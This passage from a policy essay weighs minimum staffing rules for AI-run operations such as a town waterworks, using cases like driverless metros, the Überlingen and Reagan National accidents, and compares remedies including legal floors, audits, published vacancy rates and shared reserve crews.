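Some staffing cuts are reasonable, and some minimum staffing rules have protected jobs more than safety. When American railways replaced steam locomotives with diesels, they no longer needed a fireman to tend the boiler, but labour agreements and some state laws kept firemen on many diesel trains for years. Their unions argued that a second person keeping lookout in the cab made trains safer, but in 1963 an arbitration board allowed the railways to phase out most of these jobs on freight trains. A regulator who hears the same argument about AI-run operations should ask which tasks the extra person would do and how quickly.

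Driverless metros are a better argument against staffing floors because they show that an entire job can be eliminated. Copenhagen's metro has run without drivers since 2002. Its tracks are closed to other traffic, and a train can usually stop where it is when something goes wrong. Part 53, the US reactor licensing rule, accepts a very small crew for similar reasons when a reactor stays safe without human action.

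These metros still employ people who can take over. Copenhagen has a staffed control room and roving stewards who can drive a train by hand. A stopped train full of passengers is safe for only a limited time. In July 2014, two failures halted much of Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain for hours, and some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the track. The operator needed enough staff to reach many trains at once, even though the trains needed no drivers on a normal day. Metros are good evidence against requiring a person on every train, but not against requiring a crew that can reach the trains.

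More people can also make work harder to coordinate. Some controllers at Reagan National preferred the combined post because they didn't have to keep consulting a colleague, while others valued having a second person watching. The investigators sided with the second group, but only for the traffic that night.

The strongest objection to a fixed floor is that the money might improve safety more if spent elsewhere. Suppose a $10 million storage tank, about four years' spending on the 17-person pool, would give the town another half a day of water. The town could then rely on an on-call list of people who mostly do other jobs, instead of paying three people to be on site day and night. But the tank would be a poor investment if the law required three people at the plant anyway. It would be better to let the town choose, provided it could show that a crew would arrive in time.

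### Comparing the remedies

No study found so far compares how well different remedies keep standby crews in place, so the choice depends mostly on which kind of erosion each one would stop:

| Remedy | What it is best at preventing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal floor | Cuts that pay for the company but not for the public | May outlast the reason for it |
| Outside audit | Skipped drills and lapsed skills | Auditors may check only the written rules |
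| Published vacancy rate | Jobs that stay empty for years | Managers can choose a flattering definition |
| Shared reserve | Cuts by towns that can't afford their own crew | One event may hit every town |

A legal minimum has to count the people on active duty rather than the people on the roster. After Überlingen, the BFU recommended that Zurich have at least two controllers "on active duty at all times". Zurich already had two on the roster, so a rule requiring only that would have changed nothing.

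Audits have a similar problem. An independent audit of the Swiss company in December 2000 found no critical breaches of the rules. But the company's only written rules for the night shift were in the roster, so an auditor who compared practice with the rules would have found little wrong. An auditor who visited unannounced at 2 a.m. would have found an empty chair. The town's auditor should likewise ask an operator to set a chlorine dose by hand instead of asking to see the procedure.

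Publishing vacancy rates costs almost nothing, but the figure can easily mislead. At the time of the accident at Reagan National, the tower was authorised to have 28 controllers and had 28 on its books, a vacancy rate of zero, but only 25 were available to work. A waterworks should publish the number of people who have recent practice and who answered the last test call, alongside the number it needs. Residents, insurers and rival bidders could then see a decline that doesn't show in the shift roster.

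A shared reserve makes the crew much cheaper. If twenty towns split the cost of two 17-person pools, each pays $255,000 a year instead of $2.55 million. That is less than the $0.8 million a crew is worth to each town's company, so the companies might join without any law. The reserve works only if the tanks last long enough for a crew to drive there, and its value depends on how often the towns fail together:

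| Share of failures that hit all twenty towns at once | Harm avoided | Yearly net gain per town, including the public's |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all | About $4.5 million |
| Half | 55% | About $2.4 million |
| Nine in ten | 19% | About $0.7 million |

In the same example, a town that keeps its own crew gains a net $2.25 million. Sharing a crew therefore does slightly better, even if half of all failures hit every town at once. But the averages overstate the benefit of sharing. When eighteen towns lose their water on the same night, their neighbours have no tankers or hospital beds to lend, so the harm in each town is probably greater than if it had failed alone. Towns that run the same AI should each keep at least enough people to reach a safe state, and share the crew that restores full service.

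Two inexpensive additions come from the NTSB's recommendations after the Reagan National collision. The board wants every tower to log when and why it combines another post with the controller's, which would restore and extend the rule that Reagan National had dropped. It also wants limits on how long supervisors can work without relief. A waterworks could similarly require staff to record the reason in the shift log each time one person covers two posts. Forty entries of "short of staff" in a quarter would give the manager a record that is hard to dismiss in a budget meeting.

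The NTSB also recommended limiting the number of flights in each half-hour, which would reduce the work rather than add staff. A staffing floor could include a similar rule for when the town can't meet it. If the number of ready operators fell from 17 to 14, the waterworks would have to keep its tanks fuller until it had trained three more. The extra water would give the remaining staff more time to respond, and the cost of pumping it would give the company a reason to fill the jobs.
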